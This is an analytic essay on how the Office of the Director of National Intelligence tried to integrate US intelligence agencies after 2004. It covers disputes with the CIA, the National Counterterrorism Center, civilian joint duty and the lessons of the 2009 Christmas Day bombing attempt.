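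After the Act, the FBI turned its intelligence office into a directorate that sent national requirements to the field, and made the intelligence groups in its field offices report to a senior executive responsible for intelligence. The DNI's priorities could then reach agents through the FBI's chain of command. The Bureau's leaders also had a strong motive to change, because some critics wanted to take domestic intelligence away from the FBI.

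### Writing for the president

The President's Daily Brief is a highly classified summary of intelligence for the president and a few senior officials. Until 2005, the CIA alone produced it. Fingar then took responsibility for it and tried to make it a product of the whole intelligence community, while keeping the features President Bush liked. Morell, who had once run the Brief at the CIA, thinks presidents benefited. He says that one part of one agency used to decide what they saw, but now the whole community decides and makes sure they learn of important disagreements.

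No one had to force agencies to contribute, because analysts wanted the president to read their work. This also led to fights over who would write the article on the latest threat. Michael Leiter, who directed the National Counterterrorism Center from 2007 to 2011, says too many counterterrorism analysts worked on prominent subjects such as al Qaeda's leaders, and too few on duller work that was probably more important.

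The National Intelligence Council produces National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' formal joint judgments on major questions. Its specialists, called National Intelligence Officers, come from many agencies. When Fingar became its chairman, he considered it the best integrated part of the intelligence community. He expected Congress to judge the new office by the Council's work because of the mistaken estimate on Iraq's weapons, so he made the new analytic standards conspicuous in its publications.

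Negroponte then gave the Council another CIA job, preparing intelligence papers for high-level White House meetings. Fingar agreed with the decision, but the extra work severely strained the staff and left them less time for reform.

### National Intelligence Managers

The 9/11 Commission wanted several national centers, each bringing together intelligence on a subject such as Iran or Russia. The later commission on Iraq's weapons favored "mission managers", who would assign work to analysts but leave them in their home agencies. According to an essay in The American Interest, published as President Obama took office, Negroponte appointed managers for Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, counterproliferation, and counterintelligence. His directive of December 2006 let them set priorities, assign collection and analysis, identify gaps, and recommend where money should go.

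National Intelligence Managers later took over this role, some for regions and others for topics. According to a 2024 ODNI outline, the heads of ODNI's centers serve as the managers for several topics. A manager can identify a gap in coverage of North Korea, for instance, but the people and equipment needed to fill it belong to the agencies.

Melissa Hathaway's work on cybersecurity is an early example of how much such a manager could do under favorable conditions. In March 2007 President Bush asked McConnell to assess foreign cyber threats. On April 1, McConnell told 20 agencies to each lend a senior executive to a study group under Hathaway. Every two weeks she briefed all the agency heads, the White House and its budget office. In September the group presented its plan to Bush, who told his budget director to find new money for it.

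The group then assembled a single budget request covering several agencies. It moved the CIA's cyber program from temporary counterterrorism funds into the agency's regular budget and addressed a shortage of cyber agents at the FBI. Because the money was new, one agency could gain funds without another losing them. Quarterly reports to the president listed which agencies had failed to spend their funds on the assigned work.

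Some agencies were still reluctant to tell the group about their special sources of access. Hathaway says most agencies won't send their best leaders to a joint center for fear of losing them, and the head of such a center can rarely write a borrowed officer's performance review or recommend a raise. In 2015 Clapper disbanded the task force that had grown out of her group and replaced it with the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center. Hathaway believes the new center lost the task force's management and advocacy roles, though her part in building its predecessor may affect her judgment.

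The essay in The American Interest urged Obama to make mission managers the leading officials on their subjects by 2013, with a stature comparable to the military's regional commanders. In 2026, The Cipher Brief was still discussing whether to empower National Intelligence Managers as "true enterprise leaders". The managers did gain influence inside ODNI, but at the expense of the National Intelligence Officers, who lost status and authority. Fingar had tried to prevent that loss and calls it his most distressing setback.

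### The National Counterterrorism Center

The National Counterterrorism Center is the closest the reform came to the joint action the 9/11 Commission wanted. It replaced a smaller center that George Tenet had set up inside the CIA and that many officials regarded as a CIA institution. Congress made the new center the government's main organization for analyzing terrorism intelligence and gave its director the same rank as the head of the CIA.

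#### Access to other agencies' data

The Center drew its staff from across the government, and almost half came from the CIA. Staff members knew their home agencies' files and contacts. By the time Leiter arrived, the Center had more than 300 analysts and held secure video conferences with the other counterterrorism offices three times a day. Some 80 officers eventually attended his Friday threat briefings, where an FBI analyst might mention that the Bureau had information on a suspect, or an imagery analyst might suggest a way to collect more.

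The Center also keeps the classified database of known and suspected terrorists. Before September 11, part of the government's watchlist was a set of index cards. The database feeds an unclassified FBI list that consular officers, border officials and local police can check, so an agency that submits a name gets many other people looking for that person.

Leiter says the Center had more access to intelligence than any other agency, but still struggled to get some of the most sensitive material, such as CIA reports on operations and FBI case files. He thinks agencies had good security reasons for withholding some of it, but not all. The law also limited the Center to terrorism with a foreign connection, though it could help other agencies on domestic cases. Leiter attributes this limit partly to concern for civil liberties and partly to the FBI's protectiveness, though he admits bias on the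 second point.

#### Planning without command

The Center's other job is "strategic operational planning", which means making plans that combine all the government's tools against terrorism, including diplomacy and military force. The Center can assign roles and responsibilities to lead agencies in these plans, but the 2004 Act bars its director from directing operations. For example, the Center could make the Treasury responsible for cutting off a group's money, but could not order it to freeze a particular account.

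The Center's director reports to the DNI on intelligence but directly to the president on planning. The plans reach well beyond the intelligence community, into departments where the DNI has no authority. Direct access helps only if the president takes an interest in the planning problem. Leiter says virtually everyone disliked the arrangement, and that in practice the planning effort needed the National Security Council's backing.

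The first plan was long and detailed, and Leiter says many people doubted that it did more than list what agencies were already doing. Later planners gave senior officials sets of options for particular threats, regions or terrorist groups. Some of this work embarrassed departments by showing how little money they had devoted to efforts they talked about a great deal. Leiter believes the planning made the government more effective, but concedes that its impact is hard to measure and that he is biased.

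#### Rivalry with the CIA

The CIA kept its own Counterterrorism Center, which competed with the new National Counterterrorism Center over staff, money and articles in the President's Daily Brief. Morell says most CIA officers thought their agency already did counterterrorism analysis as well as anyone could and that the new center took resources from it. Leiter defends having people outside an operation offer a second opinion on it. But he also thinks the pull toward prestigious subjects nearly had tragic consequences in the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. Congress had created a center to serve all the agencies without closing the CIA's, so part of the CIA's expertise remained under a director with little reason to give it up.

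### Civilian joint duty

The civilian joint duty program requires officers to complete at least one assignment outside their home agency before promotion to the senior ranks. The rule is modeled on the one the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 set for military officers. Future leaders would learn how another agency worked and get to know people there. An ambitious NSA officer would also have a reason to spend two years at the CIA, even if the NSA wanted to keep that officer.

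Ronald Sanders, the intelligence community's former chief human capital officer, and Michael Richter, who managed the program, wrote with Hayden and McConnell that hardly any senior leader objected to the idea. They recall that the disagreements were over details, especially who could exempt someone from the rule. Department heads choose their own senior civilians, and could cite Section 1018 to defend that power. ODNI asked the White House to settle the dispute, but the White House told it to work the matter out with the departments. Officials called the resulting 2007 directive a "treaty" because the departments agreed to take part without conceding that the DNI could make them.

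#### Exemptions

Clapper, then the Pentagon's intelligence chief, helped negotiate the compromise on exemptions. He also held a title on the DNI's staff, which let him use the DNI's authority to waive the requirement for Defense Department employees. The secretary of defense thus kept the decision within the department, while the DNI could say that the waiver power still belonged to the DNI.

Officials also fought over which jobs counted. ODNI wanted to give credit only for a real move to another agency, while the agencies put forward as many of their own positions as they could. One participant told Sanders and Richter that the meetings on this were among the worst "bureaucratic knife fights" of his 30 years in government. Morell says the CIA persuaded ODNI to give credit to all CIA chiefs of station, who run the agency's offices abroad, and to everyone who briefed the President's Daily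 Brief. He calls some of this "a bit of a stretch". Counting such jobs lets more people reach the senior ranks without working for another agency.

#### Why Sanders and Richter want a central scheme

At first, an agency advertised a vacancy, other agencies held internal competitions to nominate volunteers, and the first agency chose among them. One agency head called this "post and pray". The process was slow, and managers had to give up good people for up to two years. The armed forces can order an officer to move, but most civilian intelligence officers have to volunteer.

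In late 2008, senior administrators from the agencies met at a CIA conference center, showed one another their lists of likely future leaders, identified those who still needed an outside assignment, and traded them. Sanders and Richter consider this the best evidence that central coordination can work, but the agencies never repeated it. The program later drifted back toward separate arrangements. The NGA managed assignments centrally, while the CIA apparently returned to its old habits. By 2017 several agency heads were complaining about the quality of the volunteers.

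Sanders and Richter want agencies to pick candidates through open competition, starting at the upper-middle grades, and then plan their joint assignments. Each agency would send the DNI a succession plan for approval, and ODNI would combine these into one plan for the intelligence community. They argue that people who volunteer may not be the ones who later run the agencies, so a volunteer program can arrange many joint assignments without changing how the agencies' leaders think.

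Makridis's experience at the CIA gives this some support. He disliked joint duty because it became a "box-checking exercise", with too many mid-level officers competing for too few substantial jobs. A smaller group of selected candidates would ease that problem. Morell, who promoted joint duty inside the CIA, is more doubtful about its benefits. When he left in 2013, he did not think it had done much for the agency's performance.

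The main obstacle is that agencies would have to let the DNI approve their plans for choosing future leaders. The DNI must now require assignments between agencies, but an agency can still comply by lending the people it can most easily spare.

### Which reforms lasted

Fingar says that many, perhaps most, of his changes endured. The analytic standards did, and the Library of National Intelligence was still in use when he wrote in 2024. He also lists several that ended soon after he left:

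- a summer program on especially hard intelligence problems;
- specially trained teams, drawn from several agencies, for complex analytic work;
- regular meetings between National Intelligence Officers and journalists;
- separate ODNI directorates for analysis and collection, which he had defended so that the much larger collection side would not swamp the analysts.

Fingar's attempt to bring in more experts from outside government also achieved less than he had hoped. Most of the reforms that lasted had become part of analysts' ordinary work, while several that disappeared had needed a senior official to keep finding people and time for them. Written directives did not guarantee that a change would last, since a later Director withdrew the one that set out Fingar's powers.

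ODNI can keep Directive 203 in force, but it now has fewer people to check whether analysts follow it. In August 2025, under Director Tulsi Gabbard, ODNI (2025) announced that it would shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of that fiscal year, saying this would help it concentrate on integrating the agencies. The plan closed the office's External Research Council and Strategic Futures Group and narrowed the role of the cyber center, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI to cut workforce budget by over 700m*. Bill Pulte, acting Director until the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July 2026, also cut staff, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*.

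## What happened when agencies refused?

Most disagreements between the Director's office and the agencies ended in negotiation, which often produced a softer rule. A few escalated, and the best documented of these began in May 2009, when Dennis Blair, the third Director of National Intelligence, issued a directive and the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told his staff to ignore it. The White House took seven months to settle the dispute and sided with the CIA.

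Only a few such disputes are public in enough detail to show who decided them, and they are probably not typical. The government classifies many of the directives and rulings involved, so outsiders usually hear of a dispute when one side talks to a reporter. When an agency obeys an order, nobody has much reason to do that. Memoirs and testimony fill some gaps, but they come from people who took part in the disputes. John Pulju, who chairs the editorial board of the CIA's journal, concedes in the foreword to its 2024 special issue that the issue has little on the clashes with ODNI that "set de facto bounds on the DNI's role". The known cases can show how a Director loses or gets part of what he wants, but not how often either happens.

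### Who represents the Director abroad?

The chief of each CIA station abroad deals with the host country's intelligence services. From 2005 the station chiefs also represented the DNI. According to CBS News' *Intelligence Chiefs Clash Over Turf*, the CIA had used its station chiefs for some 50 years to manage these relationships and to coordinate, and sometimes constrain, other American agencies' work abroad. In 2008 Blair's predecessor, Mike McConnell, tried to gain some choice over who represented him, but the CIA blocked the attempt.

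Blair told senators at his confirmation hearing in January 2009 that he would use the office's powers fully and ask for more if they proved inadequate. On May 19 he signed a classified directive on his office's representatives overseas. In his *Prepared Statement of Dennis C. Blair* (2011), written for a Senate hearing, he says the directive kept the CIA station chiefs as representatives in "the great majority of cases but not always". The next day, Panetta told CIA employees that the agency was still in charge overseas, according to *Turf Battles on Intelligence Pose Test for Spy Chiefs* (Mazzetti, 2009). By May 27 the national security adviser, James Jones, was mediating the dispute, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House referees battle among U.S. spy agencies* (2009).

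Blair's best argument was that in countries where the United States has few human spies and relies on intercepted communications, the senior NSA officer might know more about the intelligence work than the station chief. CIA officials replied that a second representative would create competing chains of command inside an embassy, slow urgent operations, and leave ambassadors and foreign services unsure whom to trust. Their objection has some force, but it applied to only a few countries, since Time reported that Blair claimed the power to choose someone other than the station chief only "in rare circumstances". One person quoted by the magazine called the fight symbolic.

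The two men also disagreed about the CIA's work in Afghanistan. Blair thought the agency was doing too little to strengthen the government, and he pressed it to reduce support for warlords who helped hunt al Qaeda but contributed to corruption in Kabul. Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate intelligence committee, also thought the agency was too focused on counterterrorism. CIA officials rejected that description.

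#### Overlapping authority

Both sides could cite the executive order that President Bush had revised in 2008. The White House's *Executive Order 12333* (2008) lets the DNI make intelligence agreements with foreign governments, has the DNI set policy for such agreements, and requires the DNI to "align and synchronize" the agencies' relationships with foreign services. It also assigns the CIA director to conduct relationships with those services, coordinate how other agencies carry out theirs, and coordinate secret collection from human sources outside the United States. A DNI could reasonably claim the authority to decide who speaks for the intelligence community in a foreign capital, and the CIA director could reasonably answer that dealing with the host country's intelligence services was already the CIA's job. None of these provisions mentions a DNI representative.

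The order's wording favors Blair somewhat. The CIA director has to follow the DNI's policies on foreign relationships, and coordinates the other agencies' relationships under the DNI's "direction and guidance". The order's procedure for appealing a DNI directive is for department heads, and Panetta appealed although he did not head a department.

But the order also forbids the DNI to abrogate the CIA director's "statutory or other responsibilities", and "other" could arguably include a practice that was 50 years old. The order gave the CIA a protection that Congress had not, because Section 1018 of the 2004 Act protects department heads but does not cover the CIA director.

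The Government Executive column *Paper Chief?* (2009) said Blair's legal right should not have been in question. Time's view that a hastily written law had left the matter unclear fits the texts better.

#### The ruling

In November 2009 the White House drafted an agreement that favored the CIA. Panetta signed it almost immediately, but Blair refused, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House brokers intelligence dispute* (2009). In December Jones issued a classified memo that reserved the posts in every country for CIA officers. Vice President Joe Biden had also intervened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy missions will be reviewed*.

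Before May 2009 the CIA held these posts by custom, under an order that each side could interpret its own way. Blair's challenge led to a written White House decision in the CIA's favor, which left his office less able to claim the posts than before.

Panetta's better connections may have made Blair's defeat more likely, but they are hardly the whole explanation. Government Executive noted that Blair had met President Obama only once before Obama offered him the job, while Panetta had worked with Rahm Emanuel, the White House chief of staff, in the Clinton administration. Yet Blair was reportedly close to Jones, who ruled against him. The CIA also had a plausible case on the merits, and McConnell had lost the same argument under another president.

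#### Covert action

Jones's memo also dealt with covert action, operations in which the government hides its role. These then included drone strikes in Pakistan. Blair wanted a place in the chain of command between the White House and the CIA, and Panetta wanted the agency to keep reporting directly to the White House.

Blair's legal claim was weaker here. The 2008 order lets the DNI "oversee and provide advice" on covert programs, but it makes the CIA responsible for conducting the programs the president approves and the National Security Council responsible for reviewing how well they work. The White House rejected the change in the chain of command. As a concession, the memo required the CIA to work closely with Blair on sensitive operations.

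Days after the press reported his defeat over the representatives, Blair told his staff that new White House guidance also made him responsible for assessing the effectiveness of sensitive operations. Other intelligence officials dismissed this, saying the CIA's authority had not changed. Mark Lowenthal, a former senior CIA official, thought such reviews could be useful, but predicted that if Blair used them to run operations, there would be another fight and "the DNI is probably going to lose". The right to evaluate operations is useful to a coordinator, even though it does not include the power to stop them.

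#### Blair's departure

Blair left in May 2010, after about 16 months. He later wrote in The American Interest that he could have done more to integrate the agencies with the support of the president and his staff, but that he never got the chance because of their priorities and their habit of running national security from the White House. They had kept him out of the final meetings on Afghanistan policy in autumn 2009, while Jones was still dealing with Blair's dispute with Panetta.

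The dispute probably weakened Blair, but other things went wrong too. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Reform After Five Years*, published a month after his "abrupt departure", also describes how a Senate committee criticized the National Counterterrorism Center over the attempted airliner bombing of Christmas Day 2009. The Center was part of Blair's office, and the committee released its summary two days before he announced he was leaving.

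### Results through money and purchases

Blair had more success with a large purchase. After earlier multibillion-dollar programs had failed, Congress had put hundreds of millions of dollars for one class of technical collection system in escrow and wanted a realistic plan before it released the money. Blair asked an outside panel to examine how the intelligence community planned its budgets and bought equipment. He adopted all its recommendations and created an office to analyze costs and alternatives before he made major decisions. Blair says he then gave Congress a solid plan for the system, and that the program was under way by 2011.

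The law made the national intelligence budget Blair's job, and he had staff who could defend the figures. Whoever was building the system also needed his plan to succeed. This was therefore an easier test than the fight with Panetta, and Blair does not mention any agency that opposed him.

His predecessor, McConnell, had a harder problem with purchases. He told senators in February 2008 that the rule on joint approval of the Defense Department's major systems did not address systems that the military program also helped to fund. Each side's staff applied its own procedures, so the officials trying to buy the equipment were "getting double reviewed". McConnell and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates agreed on one set of procedures.

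The law on these purchases was at least as unclear as the rules on representatives abroad, but McConnell and Gates did not need a White House ruling. Both had money in the programs and lost time while their staffs argued, whereas Panetta could leave his station chiefs in place for as long as the dispute lasted.

### Partial compliance

Agencies could also accept a reform and then weaken it. Patrick Neary, ODNI's director of strategy, gave examples in 2010, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. In one, agencies relabeled their own jobs as joint duty. Another involved Analysis 101, a month-long joint course for new analysts. The first reactions were good, so the deputy director for analysis tried to make it mandatory. Some agencies responded by trying to eliminate it. The compromise cut the course to two weeks, made it optional and put the Defense Intelligence Agency in charge,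 and the CIA stopped taking part.

This was a smaller defeat than Blair's, and a Director would have looked foolish asking the president to rule on a training course. But once the CIA dropped out, the course could not build trust between the CIA and the other agencies, where it was most needed.

Sometimes ODNI could not easily find out whether agencies were following its priorities. In 2007 it set up a National Intelligence Coordination Center to track collection. According to Neary, the center's staff still had to request data from the agencies by hand in 2010, and relied on the big collection agencies to answer voluntarily. They had no live view of what the agencies were collecting and no quick way to order a change. Those conditions made the DNI's legal power to direct collection much less useful, because an agency could stop following a priority for some time before anyone outside noticed.

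The Congressional Research Service warns that Neary may have written partly as a frustrated official, but it finds some merit in all the criticisms it reviews.

### The CIA's withdrawal from joint assessments

A more recent dispute went on for over a year without any public ruling. In April 2025 Director Tulsi Gabbard set up a task force, the Director's Initiatives Group. According to Daily Sabah's *Intelligence feud erupts between CIA, ODNI*, CIA officials thought the group was recklessly bypassing the normal rules for sharing and declassifying intelligence, while ODNI officials complained that the CIA kept blocking the group's access. The CIA then sharply reduced its work on the National Intelligence Council's joint assessments, including some on the conflict with Iran.

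Gabbard's legal position on access looks strong, since the DNI is entitled to see nearly all intelligence. The 2008 order also lets the DNI assign analytic work to the agencies after consulting their heads. The CIA had a better argument on declassification, because the order requires the DNI to consult the head of the agency that produced the material. It is not publicly known whether her group skipped that step.

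The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, stepped in several times to calm the two agencies, according to Radar Online's *Intelligence Rift Deepens Under Trump as CIA Stops Co-Authoring Reports* (2026), which relays a Reuters investigation. By February 2026 Gabbard had closed the group, which Congress was also scrutinizing. She resigned that June. The CIA began to co-author some assessments again only in the following months, according to an official in the Reuters article excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Intelligence Sharing Has Fractured Under Trump*.

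Both agencies dispute parts of this account. A CIA spokeswoman said the agency "participates fully" in the Council's work, and an ODNI official said the Council was producing about as many assessments as usual. But Reuters spoke to five officials, some still serving and others who had left, who said the Council had not recently written an assessment mainly about the war with Iran. If they are right, the president was fighting the war without the joint judgments the Council is meant to provide.

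### What separates the wins from the losses?

| Issue | Director's legal position | Who decided | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representatives abroad, 2009 | Arguable | The national security adviser, after the vice president intervened | Seven months | The CIA won |
| Command of covert action, 2009 | Weak | The White House | Several months | The CIA kept its direct line; Blair got a promise of close cooperation |
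| Escrowed money for a collection system, 2009–2010 | Strong | Congress | Under 16 months | Congress released the money |
| Rules for buying jointly funded systems, by 2008 | Unclear | The Director and the secretary of defense | Not public | They agreed on common procedures |
| Analysis 101, by 2010 | General power over training | The office and the agencies | Not public | A shorter, optional course without the CIA |
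| Access and joint assessments, 2025–2026 | Strong on access | No public ruling | Over a year | The CIA resumed some joint work after Gabbard left |

A clear legal right of access helps, but Gabbard's did not get her group the material it wanted. Unclear law seems to encourage fights. In 2010 the president's intelligence advisory board reportedly blamed "turf wars" on ambiguities in the 2004 Act and on the different approaches of the first three Directors.

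Control of money helps when an agency wants something that the Director has to approve. It was little use to Blair against Panetta, because leaving a station chief in place required no new funds. Blair could in theory have threatened the CIA's next budget, but that budget also had to go through the White House. He writes in The American Interest that intelligence budgets had grown for so long that agencies asked for more money when they received a new assignment. He says they could take the request directly to the president's budget office or to Congress.

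Delay also favored the CIA in its disputes with Blair and Gabbard. The agency already had the station chiefs, the analysts and the files, so it could carry on as before until someone with authority over both sides ordered it to stop. In the purchasing dispute, however, delay hurt both the Director and the secretary of defense.

The CIA appears in most of these cases, although the 2004 fight in Congress was mainly about the Defense Department's agencies. Blair, a retired admiral, says he had "no stronger teammates" than the heads of the NSA, the NGA, the NRO and the Defense Intelligence Agency. He attributes his clashes with the CIA to its separate relationships with the White House, Congress and foreign intelligence services. The CIA is the one major agency whose head reports through the DNI. That reporting line should have made the CIA easier to direct, but it did not stop Panetta from taking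 his objection straight to the White House.

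## Did the agencies work together better afterwards?

By 2009 analysts could see far more of other agencies' intelligence than they could in 2001. It is much less clear whether anyone had become responsible for acting on it, or how much of the improvement came from the Director of National Intelligence. The best-documented test is the failed attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, which the White House, the Senate and a panel appointed by the Director each investigated.

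### What would count as evidence?

The most direct signs of integration are whether analysts can open other agencies' reports, whether agencies write joint assessments, and whether money and people move when priorities change. But agencies can share a great deal without anyone making good use of it. Some of the progress the office reported was even weaker evidence of results, because it consisted of steps to encourage cooperation. ODNI (2009), for example, cited the thousands of employees then on joint duty and a new policy of grading staff on collaboration.

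People care most about attacks prevented, and those are the hardest to count. The government keeps many successes secret, several agencies usually share the credit for them, and some plots fail because the bomb is faulty. For the office's fifth anniversary in April 2010, Director Dennis Blair published a list of achievements, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes. According to the list, the agencies had confirmed the purpose of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Qum and disrupted several threats to the United States by combining foreign and domestic intelligence. The office had also helped pay for some 80 new technologies, including a biometric system used to identify and capture hundreds of people in Iraq, Afghanistan and the Horn of Africa. The technologies are the easiest achievement to credit to the office, since it helped fund them. The agencies might have confirmed the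 purpose of the Qum plant without it.

Failures leave a better public record because Congress investigates them, but they are not typical either. The Intelligence Community Review Panel's *Report to the Director of National Intelligence* (2010), which Blair commissioned after the Christmas Day attempt, compares the panel's work to investigating a plane crash, and few people would judge the whole airline industry by one crash investigation.

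### The Christmas Day attempt

On December 25, 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off explosives hidden in his clothing as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam descended toward Detroit. The explosives caught fire but did not detonate, injuring him and two other passengers, and people on board overpowered him. Al Qaeda's affiliate in Yemen, Al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), had organized the plot.

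On November 18, Abdulmutallab's father had gone to the US embassy in Abuja, Nigeria, worried that his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and was planning to travel to Yemen. Embassy officials recommended putting the son on the No Fly List. American agencies also had fragments of intelligence, most of them gathered between mid-October and late December, about AQAP's plans and about a partly identified man who they now believe was Abdulmutallab. The review panel believes that if someone had combined this information, officers would have had his full name, his biography and his connection to Anwar al-Aulaqi, who was inspiring and planning attacks on the United States for AQAP.

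The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the Attempted Terrorist Attack on Northwest Airlines Flight 253* (2010) lists 14 points of failure. Most of them involve five organizations:

| Organization | What it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | The father's warning, and a record of the son's valid US visa | A misspelled name hid the visa, and nobody searched by passport number or with a tool that allows for misspellings |
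| CIA | Reports related to Abdulmutallab | One division did not search other databases, the Counterterrorism Center ran only a limited name search, and the agency did not distribute a key report until after the attack |
| NSA | Information that partly identified him | It did not pursue some chances to collect more, and did not nominate him for a watchlist on partial information |
| FBI | Relevant reports in its own systems | A wrongly configured computer profile kept an analyst from opening them |
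| National Counterterrorism Center | Access to all the relevant reporting, and a basic record of him in its database | It did no further research on him, and had not assigned analysts to follow every AQAP threat to the United States |

Analysts at the CIA, the NSA and the Center were also concentrating on AQAP's threats to Americans in Yemen, which seemed more pressing at the time.

#### Was it a failure to share?

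The White House (2010) concluded that information sharing "does not appear to have contributed" to the failure. Analysts at both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center could see all the relevant intelligence, and the reviewers thought the government had largely overcome the barriers to sharing information that existed in 2001. Blair told Congress much the same, as did the former leaders of the 9/11 Commission, Thomas Kean and Lee Hamilton, who blamed poor analysis, according to ASIS International's *9-11 Commission Co-Chairs* (2010).

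Several senators disagreed. Feinstein and Bond, the Senate committee's chairman and vice chairman, said that CIA material and signals intelligence "never reached the proper places". Senators Saxby Chambliss and Richard Burr, who had taken part in the congressional inquiry into September 11, rejected Blair's account in a statement attached to the committee's report. They said some of the errors were the same ones that investigators found the agencies had made before September 11.

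Four of the committee's 14 points describe reports that failed to reach someone who needed them. But the committee found no intent to restrict the reports that were misdirected inside the CIA, and the FBI's problem was a computer setting. One of the committee's recommendations suggests that the CIA's late report was delayed while staff were away on temporary assignments. The review panel also found outdated distribution lists. The main causes in 2009 were carelessness and poor equipment, which are easier to fix than the rules and habits that had kept agencies from sharing in 2001. The CIA's director soon ordered that counterterrorism reports from the field go out within 48 hours.

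The Senate committee wanted to give more people access to certain counterterrorism information, but the review panel opposed one of its recommendations for doing so. The panel broadly accepted that poor information sharing had not been a significant cause, though aviation security officials complained to it about their access to threat information.

#### Who was responsible for following up?

All three investigations found that responsibility had been unclear. The White House wrote that no part of the counterterrorism community had taken charge of the threat and made sure that someone followed every lead. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that no agency considered itself responsible for tracking all terrorist threats, although the 2004 Act had made the National Counterterrorism Center the primary organization for analyzing them. The Center told the committee that no single organization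 had "sole responsibility" for piecing together the intelligence. Its daily threat report covered only the most serious threats, and no single office there examined the rest.

The government had given both the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center the job of analyzing terrorism intelligence so that one might catch what the other missed, but in this case neither did. The watchlisting process shows how extra layers can make people less careful. CIA officers passed information about a suspect to the watchlisting staff at the agency's own Counterterrorism Center, who assumed the officers had already looked for other evidence and saw their own job as formatting the nomination. The National Counterterrorism Center then entered the data, relying on the CIA to have done the analysis. The FBI-led Terrorist Screening Center judged the nomination largely on what it contained. The Intelligence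 Community Review Panel wrote that at each step people assumed someone else had done the thorough work.

Chambliss and Burr called this "essentially the same problem" that the 9/11 Commission had found. That is slightly too harsh, because nobody had the job in 2001, whereas by 2009 the law had given it to an organization that interpreted it too narrowly. On April 7, 2010, Blair issued a directive that distinguished the Center's duties from the CIA's, and the Center set up a "pursuit" group to follow fragmentary leads. Neither step required another act of Congress. The panel supported both and thought the Center should lead on any threat that might reach the United States, and the CIA on terrorist operations abroad. It also noted that officials had tried to settle this division of labor many times before.

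Officers told the panel that rivalry between the two counterterrorism centers had played no direct part in the failure. The panel was skeptical, since the rivalry used up staff time that both centers said they lacked. It considered merging the centers' analytic work but decided that their legal powers and access to data were too different.

#### What could the Director have done?

The National Counterterrorism Center was part of the Director's own office, so the fact that other agencies belonged to cabinet departments can't explain the center's confusion about its duties.

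The White House also found that intelligence leaders had not assigned more analysts to the full AQAP threat, despite intelligence that the group might attack the United States. Moving people to growing threats was meant to be one of the new Director's main jobs, after George Tenet's 1998 declaration of war on al Qaeda had produced so little. Blair did warn policymakers in spring 2009 that al Qaeda could use operatives with American passports or visas, though he had in mind people trained in South Asia. Before Christmas, the National Counterterrorism Center was due to lose about 35 positions. In the week before the attack, according to the Congressional Research Service, Blair and the Center's director were discussing how to divide a $30 million cut in ODNI's funding.

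Technology was another problem. The Center's analysts had access to more than 28 separate databases and systems, most with their own log-on. To find a connection, an analyst had to search each one and compare the results. The review panel blamed the intelligence community's lack of an accepted technology strategy. The Director was better placed than any agency head to write one, since the law requires the Director's approval for purchases for the agencies' common systems.

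Even so, better coordination might not have kept Abdulmutallab off the plane. Analysts received thousands of messages a day, and the most important report on him gave no biographical details. The panel thought the government had enough intelligence to nominate him for the No Fly List, but was less sure that officials would have approved the nomination under the criteria at the time. The Senate committee acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight.

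None of the investigators was fully independent. The White House was examining a system it oversaw, though it admitted its own staff had missed the gap in responsibility. Blair appointed the four members of the review panel, one of whom worked for ODNI. The panel read the relevant intelligence and spoke with about 300 people, but had only 90 days. The Senate committee was more independent of the Director, but it published only a summary of its 55-page report. The investigators' agreement about responsibility is more convincing because they disagreed about information sharing.

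### The raid on Osama bin Laden

In May 2011 American special forces found and killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan. That month Blair, who had left office a year earlier, told a Senate committee that the agencies had worked well together on "the single most urgent national security mission", with a clear objective and the full attention of the country's leaders. He wanted the same cooperation to become normal for other missions, which implied that the agencies did not usually work together that well.

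The agencies had spent a decade looking for bin Laden before the raid. To stop the Christmas Day attempt, they would have had to recognize Abdulmutallab from scattered reports that seemed less urgent than others. A coordinator is probably most useful in cases like Abdulmutallab's, because the president's attention already gives agencies a reason to cooperate on a target like bin Laden. The raid is good evidence that the agencies could work together, but Blair did not describe anything his former office had contributed to it.

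Blair also said that integration had gone further in the field than in Washington. At one forward base, an NSA officer intercepted a conversation about killing an American in a restaurant. A CIA officer was on her way there to recruit an agent, and a quick phone call saved her life. In Iraq and Afghanistan, people from all the agencies worked in the same intelligence centers, with access to their home agencies' databases. Blair credited the dangers of the work and the officers who had joined since 2001, who had little patience with bureaucratic barriers. A Director's orders had little to do with either, though he says his office organized the money for intelligence in Afghanistan and pressed agencies to share more intelligence there.

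Washington had made less progress. Mission managers led teams that were supposed to integrate work on a country or topic. When Blair took office in 2009, several of these teams were doing well, but many others were struggling, and some high-priority subjects had no team. Two years later he still thought mission managers needed the Director's personal help to get past the agencies' limits on sharing and their control of staff and spending. Blair was arguing for a stronger Director, so he had a reason to emphasize these obstacles, but he was also describing weaknesses that had persisted during his own time in charge.

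### What did official reviews find?

ODNI's inspector general, Edward Maguire, was blunter in his office's report, *Critical Intelligence Community Management Challenges* (2008), which drew on inspections, audits and two studies the Director had requested, one of ODNI itself and one of cooperation across the agencies. Most of the employees interviewed, including many senior officials, could not clearly explain what ODNI was supposed to do. Agencies complained that it sent them duplicate requests and conflicting messages.

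Maguire found few if any consequences for an agency that failed to collaborate. Some agencies had concluded from the Director's talk of collaboration that he could manage the intelligence community only with the consent of its largest members. In January 2006 the Director's deputy asked the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to sign an agreement on their roles in local intelligence centers, but almost three years later they had not signed it.

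ODNI was also slow, with more than 20 draft directives still under review, some after more than two years. An earlier inspection had found that most analysts got much of their intelligence, especially from closely held programs, through personal relationships with colleagues elsewhere, and could not appeal if an agency refused them access. In March 2007 the Director ordered his staff to carry out all the inspector general's recommendations on this by July, but by November 2008 they had not fully carried out any. Agency resistance can explain some of this delay, but the Director's own staff also missed his deadline.

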